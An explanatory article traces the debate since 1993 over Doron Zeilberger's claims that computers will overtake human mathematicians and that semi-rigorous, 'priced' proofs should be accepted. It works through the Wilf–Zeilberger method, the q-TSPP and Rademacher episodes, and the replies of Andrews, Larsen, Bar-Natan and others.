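# How mathematicians have responded to Doron Zeilberger's claims about computers and proof

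## What Zeilberger proposed in 1993 and the mathematics behind it

Doron Zeilberger (born 1950) is an Israeli-American mathematician at Rutgers University who works in combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging finite collections of things. Since 1993 he has argued that computers will overtake human mathematicians and that mathematicians should stop insisting on a complete proof of every result, and colleagues have been responding ever since. Much of the argument goes back to a four-page essay from that year, which grew out of a technique for proving formulas by computer that he had developed with Herbert Wilf of the University of Pennsylvania.

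Zeilberger took his doctorate at the Weizmann Institute in Israel in 1976, was teaching at Temple University in Philadelphia when the essay appeared, and moved to Rutgers in 2001. He credits his computer as an author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, from the Hebrew for "three" and "one", after his first machine, an AT&T 3B1. He posts numbered essays, called Opinions, on his personal web page. Many challenge a colleague by name, and some are April Fools' jokes; the list in *Opinions of Doron Zeilberger* had reached number 193 by December 2025. The profession has still honoured his mathematics. *Curriculum Vitae of Doron Zeilberger* lists the Steele Prize of the American Mathematical Society (AMS) in 1998, shared with Wilf, the Euler Medal in 2004, and the AMS's Robbins Prize in 2016, shared with Manuel Kauers and Christoph Koutschan. The Institute of Combinatorics and its Applications (2005),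 in its citation for the Euler Medal, quoted George Andrews, who had published a rejoinder to the 1993 essay, as saying that he could not have found one of his own proofs without the principle behind Zeilberger's method.

### What a proof is for

A mathematical proof is a chain of steps from accepted starting points to a conclusion. Anyone who accepts the starting points and can follow the steps has to accept the conclusion for every case, including the infinitely many that nobody has tried. *A=B* (Petkovšek, Wilf and Zeilberger, 1997), a textbook on the computer technique, traces the idea to the Greeks of more than 2,300 years ago, who were no longer content to know facts and wanted to understand them and "to know for sure". Understanding and certainty are different aims, because a proof can convince a reader line by line without explaining why the result is true.

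In a computer-assisted proof, a program carries out steps too numerous for people to check by hand, as in the 1976 proof of the four color theorem, which states that four colors suffice for any map. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Herb Wilf wins 1998 AMS Steele Prize*, mathematicians had been reluctant to treat such results as certain because they usually could not verify that the program was free of errors and that the machine had run it correctly. A formal proof is written in a logical language so that a program can check every step, a stricter standard than journals normally require. A semi-rigorous proof, which is Zeilberger's term, is less strict because it makes a statement almost certain but leaves the costly remainder of the proof undone.

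### One identity, proved by machine

The Wilf–Zeilberger (WZ) method led Zeilberger to this idea. It finds and proves identities (statements that two expressions are always equal) in which one expression is a sum of a certain kind. Wilf and Zeilberger (1990) introduced the method in *Rational functions certify combinatorial identities*, and it won them the Steele Prize. In *Doron Zeilberger's Response to the Award of the 1998 Steele Prize*, Zeilberger (1998) dated the method to 11:05 p.m. on 24 December 1988, when Wilf telephoned to explain how to improve the one-line proofs that Ekhad was already generating.

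A simple example is the theorem that, for every n, the binomial coefficients C(n,k) add up to 2^n. C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, so for n = 3 the coefficients are 1, 3, 3 and 1, which add up to 8, or 2^3. A person would prove the theorem by counting the subsets of n things in two ways. Counting them size by size gives the sum of the coefficients, and counting the two options for each thing, in or out, gives 2^n.

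The WZ proof has no subsets in it. Divide by the right-hand side first, so that the task is to show that the numbers

F(n,k) = C(n,k) / 2^n

add up to 1. The computer then supplies a single fraction:

R(n,k) = −k / (2(n+1−k))

This fraction is the proof certificate, a short piece of data that reduces the theorem to routine algebra. Multiply it by F(n,k) and call the product G(n,k); it simplifies to −C(n,k−1) / 2^(n+1). Everything now hangs on one equation, the WZ equation, between two differences. On the left stands the change in F when n goes up by one:

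F(n+1,k) − F(n,k)

On the right stands the change in G when k goes up by one:

G(n,k+1) − G(n,k)

The two sides are equal by the rule that builds Pascal's triangle, C(n+1,k) = C(n,k) + C(n,k−1). The left side is (C(n+1,k) − 2C(n,k)) / 2^(n+1), which by this rule equals (C(n,k−1) − C(n,k)) / 2^(n+1). The formula for G gives the same expression on the right. At n = 3 and k = 1, for instance, the left side is 4/16 − 3/8 = −1/8 and the right side is −3/16 + 1/16 = −1/8.

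Next, add up the equation over all values of k. For n = 3 the numbers, in sixteenths, are as follows.

| k | F(4,k) − F(3,k) | G(3,k+1) | G(3,k) | G(3,k+1) − G(3,k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | −2 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Each value of G except the two at the ends appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. The two end values are zero. (At k = n+1 the formula for R divides by zero, so the simplified form of G is needed there.) The right side therefore adds up to zero for every n, and so does the left, so the total of the F(n,k) does not change when n goes up by one. At n = 0 the total is C(0,0)/2^0 = 1, so it is 1 for every n, which proves the theorem.

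Zeilberger used this identity in *WZ Theory, Chapter II* to answer the science writer Simon Singh. Singh held that a computer can check such a formula for individual values of n, even up to ten million, but only a human can prove it for all n. For a reader who knows the standard routine, Ekhad's proof consists only of the fraction.

The computer finds the fraction with a procedure that Bill Gosper published in 1978. Given the difference F(n+1,k) − F(n,k), the procedure either produces a suitable G or proves that none exists. Petkovšek and colleagues report that the method failed on only a handful of the hundreds of identities tried. In *WZ method demo*, Tesler (1999) ran the identity above through the algebra program Maple and got the same certificate, then gave an example of a sum that equals 1 for every n but has no such certificate. A longer relation, linking three successive values of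 n, handled that sum. The method is still in use, and *Automated Formal Proofs of Combinatorial Identities via Wilf-Zeilberger Guidance and LLMs* (2026) combines it with large language models.

A person can check the certificate with pencil and paper, which is a fairly good answer to the usual complaint that computer-assisted proofs require trusting the machine. But the fraction will convince most readers of the result without helping them understand it, whereas the subset argument explains where 2^n comes from. Petkovšek and colleagues promised never to claim that computer proofs are better than human ones, though they added "Well, hardly ever" in a footnote.

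### Putting a price on certainty

In *Theorems for a Price*, published in the AMS's *Notices*, Zeilberger (1993) asked what mathematicians should do when a method like this still works in principle but costs too much to run. He used religious language throughout, calling rigorous proof the first commandment of "the mathematical faith" and the computer a "silicon savior". He wrote that people who go on demanding rigour may one day look like "a fringe sect of harmless eccentrics".

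The cost comes from the search for certificates. In harder cases, with several sums at once and extra parameters, the program writes the certificate as polynomials with unknown coefficients, substitutes them into the WZ equation and compares the two sides term by term. The result is a system of linear equations, and proving the identity comes down to showing that the system has a solution. The small identity above already has this shape. Suppose that R(n,k) = (a + bk)/(n+1−k), with a and b unknown. The WZ equation then gives three conditions:

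−2b = 1

(n−1)b − 2a = (1−n)/2

(n+1)b + na = −(n+1)/2

The three equations have the solution a = 0 and b = −1/2 for every n, which is the same certificate as before. The system is symbolic because its coefficients contain the letter n. This isn't a problem with three equations, but in large cases the system is often huge, and solving it is very slow because the computer has to carry letters through every step.

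Zeilberger's shortcut is to put in numbers. At n = 3 the conditions are −2b = 1, 2b − 2a = −1 and 4b + 3a = −2, which a = 0 and b = −1/2 satisfy. Three equations in two unknowns usually have no solution, so finding one is evidence for the identity. For the false guess that the C(n,k) add up to 3^n, the same procedure at n = 3 would require a = 1/3 in one equation and a = −2/9 in another. Zeilberger concluded that when a large system is solvable for several values of n, the identity is almost certainly true, and that paying for complete certainty would be "a waste of money" unless the identity were known to imply the Riemann hypothesis.

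This evidence is a heuristic argument, probably a strong one in practice, but the equations in a given case are not random, and the essay does not calculate the chance of a fluke. Numerical checks can form a full proof when one knows how many are enough. Petkovšek and colleagues prove the formula for the sum of the first n cubes by testing n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, since two polynomials of degree four that agree at five points agree everywhere. For his shortcut, Zeilberger requires only "a number of special values" and does not say how many.

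Zeilberger proposed that each semi-rigorous theorem carry a price, the estimated cost of the computation that would make it certain. Other mathematicians could rely on the theorem as long as they stated its price. If statement A costs p and statement B costs q, a statement C deduced from both costs p + q. Zeilberger gave no rule for combining the small doubts about A and B. He imagined the abstract of a paper from about 2100, announcing that the Goldbach conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true with probability larger than 0.99999, and that settling it with certainty would cost $10 billion. He expected that as long chains of priced results accumulated, nobody could afford to make them all certain, and mathematicians would eventually stop keeping track of prices and go over to non-rigorous mathematics altogether.

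Zeilberger presented the long step from binomial sums to Goldbach as speculation. The WZ method covers one family of identities, and Richardson's theorem of 1968 rules out a general procedure for deciding all identities, even those built from ordinary functions such as the sine, the exponential and the absolute value. *A=B* quotes the combinatorialist David Bressoud's reply to such results, that the all-purpose proof machine may be dead "but tightly targeted machines are thriving". Nobody knew whether there would ever be one for Goldbach.

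Zeilberger later tried a semi-rigorous proof on a well-known problem. In the early 1980s Andrews and David Robbins had conjectured a formula for counting a symmetric kind of plane partition, which can be pictured as a stack of blocks fitted into a corner. Koutschan, Kauers and Zeilberger (2011) proved it in *A Proof Of George Andrews' and David Robbins' q-TSPP Conjecture*. On the paper's web page, Zeilberger recalled that the three had first given a semi-rigorous argument, which "failed to impress anyone", so they made it rigorous "in order to humor" their colleagues. Koutschan took a computation that seemed likely to take a future computer fifty years and cut it to a couple of weeks on an ordinary one. The rigorous paper won the Robbins Prize, and AMS (2015) quoted the prize citation's praise for "a tour de force of experimental mathematics", meaning research that uses computation to find,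 test and sometimes establish mathematical facts. The episode also shows a weakness in price tags, because Koutschan's ideas cut the computing time needed for certainty by a factor of more than a thousand, so a tag would have reflected the ingenuity available in 2008 as much as the difficulty of the theorem.

### Three claims that come apart

Zeilberger's writings run together three claims, and a reader can accept any one of them without the others.

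One claim is a forecast that computers will surpass people at mathematics. In 1993 Zeilberger predicted that human and machine mathematicians would win Fields Medals side by side. By 2009 he was attacking "human supremacy", his label for the belief that people will always do some mathematics that computers cannot, and he titled a 2016 Opinion "Tic-Tac-Toe, Checkers, Chess, Go, and next is MATHEMATICS!" He was less confident in his Steele Prize response, where he wrote that computers by themselves were "not yet capable of creating the most beautiful math" and that people do much better work in collaboration with them. The forecast is compatible with rigour, since a machine that surpasses every human mathematician might do so with complete proofs.

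When Zeilberger claimed that certainty is overrated, he was advising mathematicians on what is worth paying for. That advice could be sound even if computers never became more than fast calculators. He returned to the claim in a 2005 Opinion whose title includes the words "Dump (Rigorous) Proofs", and in a 2008 Opinion titled "If You Want Mathematical Truth, You Better Pay For It!"

Zeilberger also claimed that what people can prove is trivial, but he has used the word in two senses. He listed ten identities, beginning with 2 + 2 = 4 and ending with the Atiyah–Singer index theorem, which links analysis and topology, and the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. He called the first eight trivial and thought it quite likely that people would say the same of the last two within two hundred years. "Trivial" here means that a routine procedure settles the matter, however deep the result looked to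 its discoverers. He remarked that 2 + 2 = 4 was very deep when cave-dwellers first found it. In his Opinions, the word is closer to an insult. In the first Opinion, he calls topology "the slum of combinatorics" and warns specialists that their subject "will soon be trivialized". A topologist could reject that description and still agree that a machine may one day settle every question in the field.

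## The dispute over almost-certain results, 1994 to 2013

In October 1993, the month Zeilberger's essay appeared, *Scientific American* ran a cover story on a similar theme, *The Death of Proof* (Horgan, 1993). John Horgan, a staff writer at the magazine, told general readers that mathematicians might have to accept their results as only provisionally true. He pointed to proofs too long for most experts to evaluate, computer experiments, and calculations that establish only a probability of truth. One of his main sources was William Thurston, a Fields medallist who wanted a more intuitive style of mathematics and had overseen a video illustrating one of his own theorems.

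Angry letters followed. Thurston had read a draft and liked it, but he also wrote in, proposing "The Life of Proof" as a better title, according to Scientific American's *How William Thurston (RIP) Helped Bring About "The Death of Proof"*. David Hoffman, who used computer graphics to study minimal surfaces (the shapes that soap films take), accused Horgan of sensationalism. Hoffman and Hermann Karcher then gave the name "Horgan surface" to an object that computer modelling had suggested was a minimal surface, but further study suggested was not. Horgan cheerfully recounts in *The Horgan Surface and the Death of Proof* that they had no proof of this either, and that Matthias Weber supplied one in 1998 for the most symmetric case. These responses were all aimed at Horgan, while George Andrews, an authority on partitions at Pennsylvania State University, replied to Zeilberger.

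### Andrews's three conditions

In 1994 the *Mathematical Intelligencer* reprinted Zeilberger's essay together with Andrews's rejoinder, "The Death of Proof? Semi-Rigorous Mathematics? You've Got to Be Kidding!" Andrews did not object to using computers. He called the WZ method "a godsend", and in 1993 he had published a short proof of a theorem of Jacobi's with Zeilberger and Ekhad as co-authors. But he found "not one scintilla of evidence" in Zeilberger's results that mathematics was about to become non-rigorous. He also worried about the essay's effect on schools, where some reformers were already questioning the importance of proof and would welcome its argument.

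Andrews said the evidence would have to be an identity that Zeilberger's computer had discovered, that mattered to some mathematics outside the study of identities, and that was too complicated for Zeilberger's own algorithm to prove. The requirement about complexity matters most, because the WZ method gives a complete proof whenever it works. Only a worthwhile identity that the method could not prove would give anyone a reason to settle for less than rigour. The requirement that the computer make the discovery is harder to justify, since an almost-certain identity would be just as useful if a person had found it. On the main point, Andrews was right in 1994. Kauers, Koutschan and Zeilberger (2008) conceded in *A Proof of George Andrews' and Dave Robbins' q-TSPP Conjecture* that Zeilberger had had no natural examples when he proposed the idea.

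Andrews soon found identities that the program could not prove. At a conference in June 1994, he rolled out on the floor a computer-generated proof that filled 14 transparencies taped together. Ekhad and Zeilberger (1998), in *Curing the Andrews Syndrome*, traced the length to a typo in Zeilberger's code, and the corrected program's proof took up less than one transparency. By then, Andrews had developed his own method for the same identity and used it to find nineteen new ones. The corrected program ran out of memory on eighteen of the twenty identities.

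The difficulty was the usual system of linear equations, whose coefficients here contained three letters. Ekhad and Zeilberger showed that they could decide whether the system had a solution by checking whether a certain determinant was zero. The determinant is a polynomial, so finding that it was zero at enough points would prove that it was zero everywhere, and they could calculate how many points were enough. Testing all of those points proved an identity rigorously but took about a week of computing. Testing a fraction of them took very little time and, by their estimate, left almost no doubt that the identity was true. They ran the full test on one identity and offered to run it on the others for $300 each.

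This supplied the count missing from the 1993 essay but did not meet Andrews's conditions, because a person had discovered and proved the identities and the algorithm could also prove them, given a week. Andrews and Zeilberger remained friends despite the argument. In *Opinion 93*, a tribute for Andrews's seventieth birthday, Zeilberger (2008) wrote that "with 'enemies' like George, I don't need any friends".

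### The strange digits of pi

Andrews's rejoinder also contained a counterexample, which concerned explanation more than certainty. Gregory's series gives pi as

π = 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …)

and it converges very slowly. After 500,000 terms the sixth decimal is still wrong, and one would expect the digits after it to be worthless. Most of them are correct, as the decimals show when set out in blocks of six.

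| Decimals | 1–6 | 7–12 | 13–18 | 19–24 | 25–30 | 31–36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π | 141592 | 653589 | 793238 | 462643 | 383279 | 502884 |
| 500,000 terms | 141590 | 653589 | 793240 | 462643 | 383269 | 502884 |

The reason lies in the form of the error. Let N be twice the number of terms, so that N = 10^6 here. The amount by which the sum falls short of pi is then

2/N − 2/N^3 + 10/N^5 − …

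The leading correction is 2 in the sixth decimal place, the next is 2 in the eighteenth, and the third is 10 in the thirtieth. Each changes only a digit or two.

A short calculation shows where the coefficients come from. Call the error g(N). Gregory's sums fall alternately below and above pi, and the step from one to the next is a single term of size 4/(N+1), so

g(N) + g(N+2) = 4/(N+1)

Suppose that g(N) = a/N + b/N^3 + c/N^5 + …, and write M for N+1. Since 1/(M−1) + 1/(M+1) = 2/M + 2/M^3 + …, comparing the terms in 1/M gives 2a = 4, and comparing those in 1/M^3 gives 2a + 2b = 0. So a = 2 and b = −2, and the next comparison gives c = 10. The calculation assumes that the error has an expansion of this form, which Jonathan Borwein, Peter Borwein and Karl Dilcher justified in 1989. They also identified the coefficients as twice the Euler numbers.

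Zeilberger (1996) reports in *Opinion 10* that Andrews said a computer had found the pattern, but it took people of the Borweins' calibre to prove and explain it. Zeilberger had just heard from the mathematician Gert Almkvist, who could get the expansion from one line of Maple in less than a second. The line takes the sum of the first n/2 terms, subtracts pi, removes the alternating sign and expands the result in powers of 1/n. Zeilberger concluded that computers are "just as good at EXPLAINING" facts as at discovering them, and that mathematicians should spend their time programming computers to prove things.

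Almkvist's line answers part of Andrews's argument by showing that an expansion in powers of 1/n is routine to find once someone asks for it. But asking for it is a large part of the explanation, and Almkvist asked seven years after the Borweins and Dilcher had published theirs. Maple also stops at whatever power the user chooses, so its output does not show that the pattern of Euler numbers continues for ever. The calculation is not semi-rigorous, because Maple derives the coefficients by exact symbolic rules. The example therefore supports Zeilberger's forecast about what machines will do, but it does not weaken Andrews's objection to almost-certain mathematics.

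The Borweins, who were leading experimental mathematicians themselves, had a mixed view of Zeilberger. In a 1996 article in the *Mathematical Intelligencer*, written with Roland Girgensohn and Sheldon Parnes, they asked why he was so willing to give up on absolute truths, and suggested that "he is pursuing deeper truths". They sided with Andrews in treating the loss of certainty as a real sacrifice, but credited Zeilberger with a serious reason for making it. Zeilberger liked the remark enough to quote it three years later.

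### A proof "modulo a finite amount of routine calculations"

Zeilberger got his natural example in 2008, from the conjecture of Andrews and David Robbins about plane partitions. The stacks of blocks in question are totally symmetric, meaning that they look the same when the three directions of the corner are interchanged. Blocks that change places with one another under these interchanges form an orbit. The conjecture says that if each stack in a cube of side n contributes q raised to its number of orbits, the contributions add up to the product of the fractions

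(1 − q^(i+j+k−1)) / (1 − q^(i+j+k−2))

over all whole numbers i ≤ j ≤ k from 1 to n. In a cube of side 2 the eight blocks form four orbits, and a stack has to acquire them in a fixed order, starting from the corner. That makes five stacks, with 0 to 4 orbits, and a total of 1 + q + q^2 + q^3 + q^4. The product has four fractions, which cancel down to (1 − q^5)/(1 − q), the same polynomial. John Stembridge had proved the case q = 1, which only counts the stacks, in 1995.

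Soichi Okada had shown that the conjecture would follow from a formula for a determinant of size n, if the formula held for every n. Kauers and colleagues tried to prove the formula by induction on n. The determinant of size n equals the determinant of size n − 1 multiplied by a weighted sum of the entries in the last row, so a good enough description of the weights would reduce the problem to identities that known algorithms can prove.

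Nobody had such a description, so they guessed one. They computed the weights for sizes up to 35 and looked for a recurrence, a rule that gives each weight in terms of earlier ones, with 440 unknown coefficients. The equations were too large to solve with q as a variable, so they solved them with q set to 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 150, working with remainders modulo a large prime, and combined the results into a general rule. At q = 2, the rule correctly predicted the weights for sizes 36 to 200, which they had not used to find it. Its coefficients were also whole numbers no larger than 43, and its polynomials split into simple factors, both of which would be unlikely if the rule had fit the data by chance.

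They had not proved that the guessed weights satisfy the required identities for every n. Checking the first L cases would in principle have been enough, where L is the order of another, unknown recurrence. They thought L would be below 400. They had checked 30 cases with q as a variable and 100 with random numbers substituted for q. They offered to fill in the details for ten million dollars.

The *Séminaire Lotharingien de Combinatoire*, a combinatorics journal, was willing to publish the paper if the authors changed the title and toned down the claim to have a proof. By the authors' account, the editors and referees objected that the plan might fail, which would leave nothing. The authors replied that the editors were more likely not to exist, and perhaps to be characters in a giant's dream, than the plan was to fail. They withdrew the paper, and it appeared instead in *The Personal Journal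 of Ekhad and Zeilberger*. In the abstract of his talk *Why Semi-Rigorous Proofs are at least as good as so-called Rigorous Proofs*, Zeilberger (2009) agreed with the editors that there was no rigorous proof of what the title claimed, but denied that the title was misleading.

The editors had the stronger argument. They were willing to print the almost-certain result and asked only that its title not call it a proof, which is close to Zeilberger's own idea of a price tag. The remaining calculation was finite, but calling it "routine" claimed more than that, because nobody could be sure it would confirm the result until someone did it.

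Koutschan (2009), in *Eliminating Human Insight*, completed the computation for q = 1 but reported that he could not yet prove the full conjecture because of the extra variable q. Within a year, Koutschan, Kauers and Zeilberger (2010) proved it in *Proof of George Andrews's and David Robbins's q-TSPP conjecture*. They started from a larger guess for the weights, about 30 megabytes of recurrences, and attached certificates of up to 7 gigabytes, which they estimated would fill more than a million pages and weigh about 2.5 tons. The standard algorithms could not construct certificates of that size, so the three used other methods. Anyone with enough patience and programming skill can check the certificates independently, without knowing how they were found.

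The unknown recurrence for the last of the identities turned out to have order 12. The thirty cases checked in 2008 had been more than enough for that identity, but no one knew this at the time.

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the full proof in 2011, with Andrews as the paper's editor. In an email about the press coverage (*Doron Zeilberger's March 2, 2011 Email message to Manuel Kauers*), Zeilberger (2011) admitted that the *Séminaire* would gladly have taken the rigorous version and that PNAS would not have taken the earlier one under any title. So neither journal was refusing computer proofs as such.

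### Rademacher's conjecture and three rejections

The next test went worse for Zeilberger, though he was right about the mathematics. It began with a conjecture that Hans Rademacher, who had been Andrews's teacher, left in a book published after his death. A partition of a number is a way of writing it as a sum without regard to order. The partitions into at most N parts are encoded in the fraction 1/((1−x)(1−x^2)…(1−x^N)), which can be split into simpler fractions. For N = 2 the result is

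1/((1−x)(1−x^2)) = −(1/4)/(x−1) + (1/2)/(x−1)^2 + (1/4)/(x+1)

The coefficient of 1/(x−1) is −1 for N = 1, −1/4 for N = 2 and −17/72 for N = 3. Rademacher had found a similar splitting for the infinite product, which covers all partitions, and he conjectured that each coefficient approaches the corresponding one in that splitting as N grows. According to his conjecture, the coefficient of 1/(x−1) should approach −0.2929….

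Rademacher computed the coefficients up to N = 5, with a mistake in the last set, and Andrews reached N = 8 in 2003. In *Rademacher's infinite partial fraction conjecture is (almost certainly) false* (2011), Sills and Zeilberger found a quick way to compute each set of coefficients from the one before, since going from N − 1 to N adds only one factor. They reached N = 1000. At N = 25 the coefficient comes within about 0.00003 of Rademacher's predicted value. After that it starts to swing up and down, peaking roughly every 32 steps, and soon each peak is several times as high as the last. They conjectured that the swings grow without limit.

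Three journals rejected the paper. The editors' reasons are known from Zeilberger's *Opinion 121* (2012), which gives only his side. He says that Andrews, handling the paper for PNAS, rejected it as "only experimental", and that *Mathematics of Computation* found it interesting but "only computational". *Experimental Mathematics* replied that it "does not ring with enduring significance", but Zeilberger suspected that its real reason was the same as the other two journals'. Its referee had also criticised the conjecture about the swings. In *Doron Zeilberger's Email Message to Yuri Tschinkel* (2012), he protested to the journal's editor that the conjecture was entirely explicit and might lead to a rigorous proof. He invited the three editors to admit their error in public. The paper came out in 2013 in the *Journal of Difference Equations and Applications*.

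Andrews's two decisions at PNAS were consistent. He accepted a proof that no human could read and refused numerical evidence that anyone could plot on a graph, so his standard was whether a result had been proved and had little to do with whether people or machines did the work.

By the end of 2013, Drmota and Gerhold had rigorously disproved the conjecture. Their paper, *Disproof of a conjecture by Rademacher on partial fractions* (2013), showed that for large N the coefficient behaves like b^N/N^2 multiplied by a wave, where b is about 1.07 and the wave has a period of about 31.96. The exponential part grows by a factor of about 8.81 in each period. Sills and Zeilberger had measured a factor of 8.09 between their peaks at N = 739 and N = 771. The division by N^2 explains the difference, since 8.81 × (739/771)^2 is about 8.09. Cormac O'Sullivan independently disproved the conjecture by a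 different method. In *Asymptotics for the partial fractions of the restricted partition generating function I* (2015), he called the earlier numerical evidence "convincing".

The numerical evidence was less reliable on the details. Sills and Zeilberger had conjectured that the peaks would eventually recur every 32 steps. Strictly speaking, that is false, because the period is 31.96 and a peak therefore slips back by one step about every 27 cycles. They had noticed the slippage in their data and called the evidence for it "very meager". When they extended the computation to 2,000 terms in April 2012, the peaks had slipped again.

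### How far near certainty can be trusted

Both almost-certain claims turned out to be true, which counts in Zeilberger's favour, and the people who doubted them in print had no mathematical reason to think them false. But these are only two cases, and Zeilberger chose them. Horgan's article had already described a false conjecture about the whole numbers, by Franz Mertens. It held for the first 10 billion of them, but mathematicians refuted it in 1984, and the first failure may be as far out as 10^(10^70). Drmota and Gerhold similarly warned that in some problems of number theory the true behaviour appears only at very large values.

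Zeilberger had better evidence in his two cases than a long run without a counterexample. The plane partition recurrence had passed tests that an accidental fit would almost surely have failed, and the computed Rademacher coefficients were moving away from their supposed limit faster and faster. An experienced mathematician can see why this evidence deserves more trust than the evidence for the Mertens conjecture, but nobody had a rule for turning that judgement into a probability.

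No one had to build on either result while it was still uncertain, and building on uncertain results was the part of Zeilberger's proposal with the most at stake. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested why mathematicians have not done this in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, which looked back on Horgan's article and was not a reply to Zeilberger. He suggested that the person who obtains a non-rigorous result may know when to trust it, but others usually find that much harder to tell. If even one group in a field insists on rigour, the work it relies on must be rigorous too, so the pressure for proof grows as mathematicians collaborate more.

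## Understanding, tone and the four color theorem, 1999 to 2013

Andrews had defended certainty as an aim of proof. By 1999 Zeilberger was telling mathematicians to stop proving theorems and write programs instead, so most of his critics that year defended proof's other aim, understanding.

Zeilberger wrote Opinion 36 in March 1999 for the *Notices*, which had published his essay on priced theorems. He began with Levi ben Gerson, a rabbi whose textbook of 1321 contains about fifty theorems with rigorous proofs. One of them is that (a+b)c = ac + bc, which ben Gerson proved in words over about half a page. Anyone who has learned school algebra now regards it as routine. Zeilberger predicted that computer algebra would soon make every theorem known in 1999 just as routine, including Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved a few years earlier. He argued that mathematicians should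 translate what they knew into Maple or a similar language, to give computers a head start on problems such as the Riemann hypothesis. He added that those who loved proving things could continue for fun, just as he went jogging although he owned a car.

He also offered a "meta-proof" that Fermat's Last Theorem was already trivial, because a human had proved it and humans have "a tiny RAM" and unreliable circuitry. By the same reasoning, every theorem a person can prove is trivial.

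The editors of the *Notices* declined the essay. Zeilberger emailed it to colleagues, and his student Aaron Robertson posted it to two internet newsgroups. Zeilberger then put many of the replies, including hostile ones, on his website as *Responses to Opinion 36* (1999).

### Ideas, depth and triviality

Ira Gessel, a combinatorialist at Brandeis University, found the triviality argument "neither convincing nor (what is worse!) interesting". He did not explain why, but the weak point is where it infers that a problem is easy because its proof fits in a small memory. A proof that fits in a human head is short and therefore easy to check, but it can still be very hard to find. Zeilberger relied on this difference in *Opinion 51* (2003), where he counted the factorization of a 400-digit number as potentially deep, although a computer can check it with one multiplication. Gessel also rejected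 the prediction that computers would soon prove everything people could, and complained that Zeilberger had given no reason for it. The complaint was fair, though the prediction has held up better than the meta-proof.

Dror Bar-Natan of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem objected that "Mathematics is not about proofs, it is about ideas". He had counted 29 uses of "proof" and related words in Opinion 36 and none of "idea". He thought mathematicians had left path integrals, a powerful but non-rigorous tool of quantum physics, to the physicists by insisting on formal proof in every paper. He agreed with Zeilberger that the profession overvalued proof, but disagreed about what mathematicians should do instead. His objection counts against Opinion 36 as career advice, since someone still has to decide which concepts to define and which questions to ask. It has less force against the forecast,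 because it includes no reason why a machine could not have ideas too.

Michael Larsen of Indiana University distinguished a proof's depth from its length. His example was the claim that every odd number from 7 upwards is the sum of three primes, which in 1999 was known to hold beyond some enormous number C. Larsen imagined a computer powerful enough to check every case up to C, which would complete the proof and make it far longer, but no deeper. Harald Helfgott's 2013 proof took roughly this form, and *Machine-Assisted Proofs* (Davenport and Poonen 2018) lists it among the milestones of the field. Helfgott lowered C until a computer could check the remaining cases. On Larsen's view, all of the proof's depth lies in the work of lowering C.

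Larsen held that a deep proof has explanatory power. It forces readers to rearrange their thinking about a large body of material, and it seems inevitable afterwards. Zeilberger measured depth by how much computation the shortest proof requires. In *Yavor Iliev's Feedback on 51 of Doron Zeilberger*, the programmer Yavor Iliev gave a good counterexample to Zeilberger's measure. The discovery of irrational numbers is technically simple, yet many people would call it deep. Zeilberger had partly conceded the point by describing his 400-digit examples as "kind of boring".

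Larsen's definition has its own difficulty, because explanatory power depends on the reader. Existing computer proofs did not bother him, but he would be troubled if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis and told mathematicians that the approach was probably too difficult for a human to grasp. After AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026, Brumfiel (2026) asked in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution* whether anyone would ever understand the proof.

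The classic case for understanding is William Thurston's 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. It was a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who wanted to separate speculative mathematics from proved results, not to Zeilberger. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), Thurston held that mathematicians produce human understanding and that formal checking is not the main source of the reliability of mathematics. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) applies the idea to Zeilberger's own example. If a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990, mathematicians would have known the theorem was true but would still have had to discover the ideas that made Wiles's proof important. Opinion 36 has no good answer to this, because Zeilberger's measure of triviality gives those ideas no weight.

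### Supporters and a softer version

Simon Plouffe, an experimental mathematician known for his work on pi, endorsed Opinion 36 "fully". He said he had always been poor at proving things and had spent 25 years computing with numbers and sequences instead. Marko Petkovšek, Zeilberger's co-author on *A=B*, pinned the essay to his office door, but he would have phrased it "much more cautiously" and expected few mathematicians to support it. He wrote that the WZ method and its relatives covered only a tiny part of mathematics, and that Zeilberger's case needed evidence from fields that nobody had begun to automate, such as graph theory.

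Andrej Bauer, who had worked with automated theorem provers, defended the idea but not the timetable. He agreed that a large store of mathematical knowledge would help computers prove theorems if they could work with its meaning. But he thought nobody yet had a good language for writing it down, so entering it into Maple would be a waste of time. He expected the right tools in two or three decades, and guessed that in thirty years computers would be as good at mathematics as they were at chess in 1999.

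That April, Zeilberger softened his position in Opinion 37. His real view, he wrote, was that proving theorems and programming computers to prove them were equally important. He said he had exaggerated because 99 percent of mathematicians could not write a non-trivial program, and had predicted full automation only for dramatic effect. He also argued that programming a subject is the best way to understand it, because a computer will not let anyone skip a step. He thought the fact that one algorithm proves hundreds of binomial identities mattered more than why any particular one is true.

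This was a better argument than the meta-proof. An algorithm that handles hundreds of identities meets Larsen's test, because it makes mathematicians rearrange their thinking about a large body of material. Zeilberger even praised a new three-page proof by the Fields medallist Alain Connes of Morley's theorem, a result about triangles that Zeilberger's own Maple program could verify in seconds.

### "Lunacy or satire"

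The tone of Opinion 36 drew almost as much comment as its argument. In one of the newsgroups, David desJardins said he would "wholly support" a modest call for mathematicians to use computers more, but read the essay as "either lunacy or satire". Greg Kuperberg, a mathematician, compared it to "shock art", which he liked when he was in the mood. He thought the thesis partly true and objected only to the attack on the editors of the *Notices*. In reply, Zeilberger called Kuperberg "yet another HCP (Human Chauvinist Pig)".

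A sharper exchange followed in 2006, after the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A* rejected Zeilberger's paper on counting tilings by computer. He complained in Opinion 72 that human mathematicians dismissed such work as "just a computer program". The blog post *Reacting to Rejections* (2006) quotes him telling the journal that the paper was "way too good for it". The blogger gently remarked that people are probably not well equipped to judge their own masterpieces.

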